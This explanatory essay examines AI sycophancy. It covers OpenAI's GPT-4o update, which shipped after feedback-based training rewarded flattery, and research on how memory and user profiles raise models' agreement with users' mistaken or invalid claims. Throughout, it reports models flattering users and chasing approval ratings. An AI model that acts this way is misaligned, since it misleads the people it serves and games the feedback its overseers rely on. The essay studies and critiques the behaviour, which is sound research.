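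OpenAI's tests before release covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the results looked good. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. The trial used measures such as thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences, so flattering answers that won approval would have counted as successes, as they had in training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the user data were positive.

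Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to offer some users an optional early trial. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI had published a few days earlier, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities.

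OpenAI pooled many people's thumbs feedback to train one model for everyone, so the incident is evidence about population models, not about a preference model fitted to one person. A personal model might learn that a user rates flattery low, but it might also learn to flatter only the users who reward it, as the language models trained on simulated approval did.

Pooled approval doesn't always favour agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena, where people vote between answers to their own questions, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 28 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 percent, and the rest were ties. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from annotators in five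 countries, the gap was only 1.5 points.

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. The datasets differed more when the user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, where the agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena is probably closer to ChatGPT's thumbs ratings, because in both cases people judge answers to their own questions.

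### Whether memory makes assistants more agreeable

OpenAI said that memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Several groups have since measured how having information about its user affects an assistant. They supplied this information as text in the model's input, not through a preference model fitted to ratings, so the experiments test whether knowing about a person makes an assistant more agreeable, not what happens when a system optimises for that person's approval.

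Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, about 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person had done anything wrong. The table gives each model's rate without any context and the estimated change, in percentage points, from adding a student's conversations or a memory profile distilled from them:

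| Model | Rate without context | With conversations | With memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

In the first three models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information in the profile. Llama 4 Scout also became 15 points more agreeable after long conversations unrelated to the user, so personalisation does not explain all of its increase.

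An experiment without such an instruction had a different result. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, gave nine models randomly generated descriptions of a user's age, education, personality and similar traits. On dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, the models gave more emotional validation and hedged more, but were no more likely to absolve the user. The descriptions made the models challenge the user's view of the problem more often when the user asked for open-ended advice, but made them more open to the user's position in debates. The kind of conversation and the instructions may therefore determine whether personal information leads to agreement or only to a warmer tone.

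Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on messages written to tempt an assistant into agreeing with a particular invented person. Placing that person's profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average, while somebody else's profile made little difference. The increase with the matching profile ranged across the models from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. They describe this as a stress test, so the figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in normal use.

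*PersistBench* (2026) tested five models with and without stored memories on 200 cases designed to test for sycophancy. Removing the memories reduced the failure rate substantially, to about 30 percent. Some of the remaining failures may be grading errors, because the language model that graded the answers was still given the memories and might have counted answers that matched them by coincidence as sycophantic.

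How a system stores what a user has said can affect its answers more than how much it stores. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then asked the model a question on the same subject. It measured how often the model dropped an answer it had previously got right and adopted the user's error. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 did this 5.7 percent of the time when it could read the whole conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes from a conversation, the rate was between 18.1 and 41.2 percent. On science questions, the rate never exceeded 4 percent.

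Bensal and colleagues think the notes keep the user's claim but omit the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the system behind the 41.2 percent, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported or criticised the mistaken belief. When the user admitted the mistake after criticism, the rate fell from 42.1 to 6.9 percent. Notes of correct beliefs also led models to correct their answers to 72 to 87 percent of the moral questions they had first got wrong. The models seem to have relied on whatever the notes contained, which produces agreement with the user even if the model has no tendency to flatter.
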